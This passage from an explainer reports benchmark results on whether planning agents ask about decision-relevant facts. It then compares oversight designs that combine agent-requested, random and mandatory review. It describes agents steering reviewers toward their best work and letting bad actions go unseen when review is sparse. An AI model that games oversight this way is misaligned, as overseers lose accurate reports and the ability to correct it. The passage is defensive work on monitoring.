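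In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) test whether agents ask about the facts that affect their decisions. Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as delivery routes and staff schedules, in which a simulated operator knows facts missing from the records. An optimisation program calculates how much each fact matters by finding the plan with the smallest worst-case loss for an agent that doesn't know whether the fact is true. If the same plan is best either way, the fact has no value. In a sweet-making task, for example, the current price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from \$3,250 to \$2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. Many useful facts have a "twin", which is a similar fact about another object and doesn't affect the plan.

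| Model | Useful facts learned before the first plan | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% |

The agents had only a weak preference for facts that mattered. This preference disappeared on 17 large tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of their irrelevant twins. Across all the tasks, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out, even though it planned almost perfectly when given every fact. Each model ran only once per task, so small differences between models mean little.

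Tang and colleagues also let the operator reject a plan, after which the agent could revise it up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked less than one question per task on average, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions, where 1 means an unworkable plan. On the easy and medium tasks, the other three models had average losses of at most 0.13 after revisions. A review that the agent didn't request can therefore correct some of the mistakes it made by not asking.

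When replying to a wrong plan, the 19 human participants left out the fact that would correct it 43% of the time, while an ordinary simulated operator did so 7% of the time. The main tests used a simulated operator adjusted to behave more like the participants.

Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps found. Asking therefore has a positive expected per-question reward when the chance of addressing a gap is above 25%. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more of the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. But this reward can be computed only if the gaps are known, and the designers knew them because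 they had created them.

### Combining agent requests with mandated review

Since agents miss some problems and random samples miss others, an overseer can combine several kinds of review.

| Design | Failure it guards against | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests with a random minimum | Confident mistakes and self-serving requests | Rare, serious actions |
| Prices set by the overseer | More requests than people can answer | An agent that doesn't value unseen rewards |
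| Mandatory review of high-stakes actions | Rare, serious actions | Risks outside the listed classes |

If the overseer reviews a minimum share of actions at random, every action has some chance of review, whether or not the agent requests it. The overseer can then estimate average performance from the random reviews and use the requested ones to teach the agent. Comparing the two groups also tests how the agent chooses what to submit. If the average reward is 0.9 in requested reviews and 0.6 in random ones, the agent is probably requesting reviews mostly of its best work.

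Like a minimum rate of random review, Parisi and colleagues' exploration method in *Beyond Optimism* keeps returning to neglected actions, but less and less often. The minimum review rate can't safely fall to zero in the same way while training is still changing the agent.

An overseer could also vary the query cost, as Krueger and colleagues suggested, by raising it when reviewers are busy and lowering it for unfamiliar tasks. This works only if the agent has an incentive to observe the reward. If unseen rewards count as zero, lowering the query cost from 0.6 to 0.3 adds reviews only of actions that the agent expects to be worth between 0.3 and 0.6, and the worst actions still go unreviewed.

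Mandatory review suits actions that are rare or hard to undo, and it can happen before the agent acts, when a correction is still useful. The overseer should define which actions require review using facts that people can check, such as the size of a payment. Relying on the agent's own description would again let the agent decide what people review.

These designs compete for the same reviewers. Suppose an overseer with 500 reviews for 10,000 actions uses 100 on high-stakes actions, 100 on random checks and 300 on the agent's requests. The random checks still measure average performance to within about 0.05, even if every reward is 0 or 1. But the chance that an action outside the high-stakes classes is randomly checked falls to about 1%, from 5% if all 500 reviews were random. For a bad action of this kind with $g = 0.1$, the penalty needed to deter it therefore rises from 2 to about 10.
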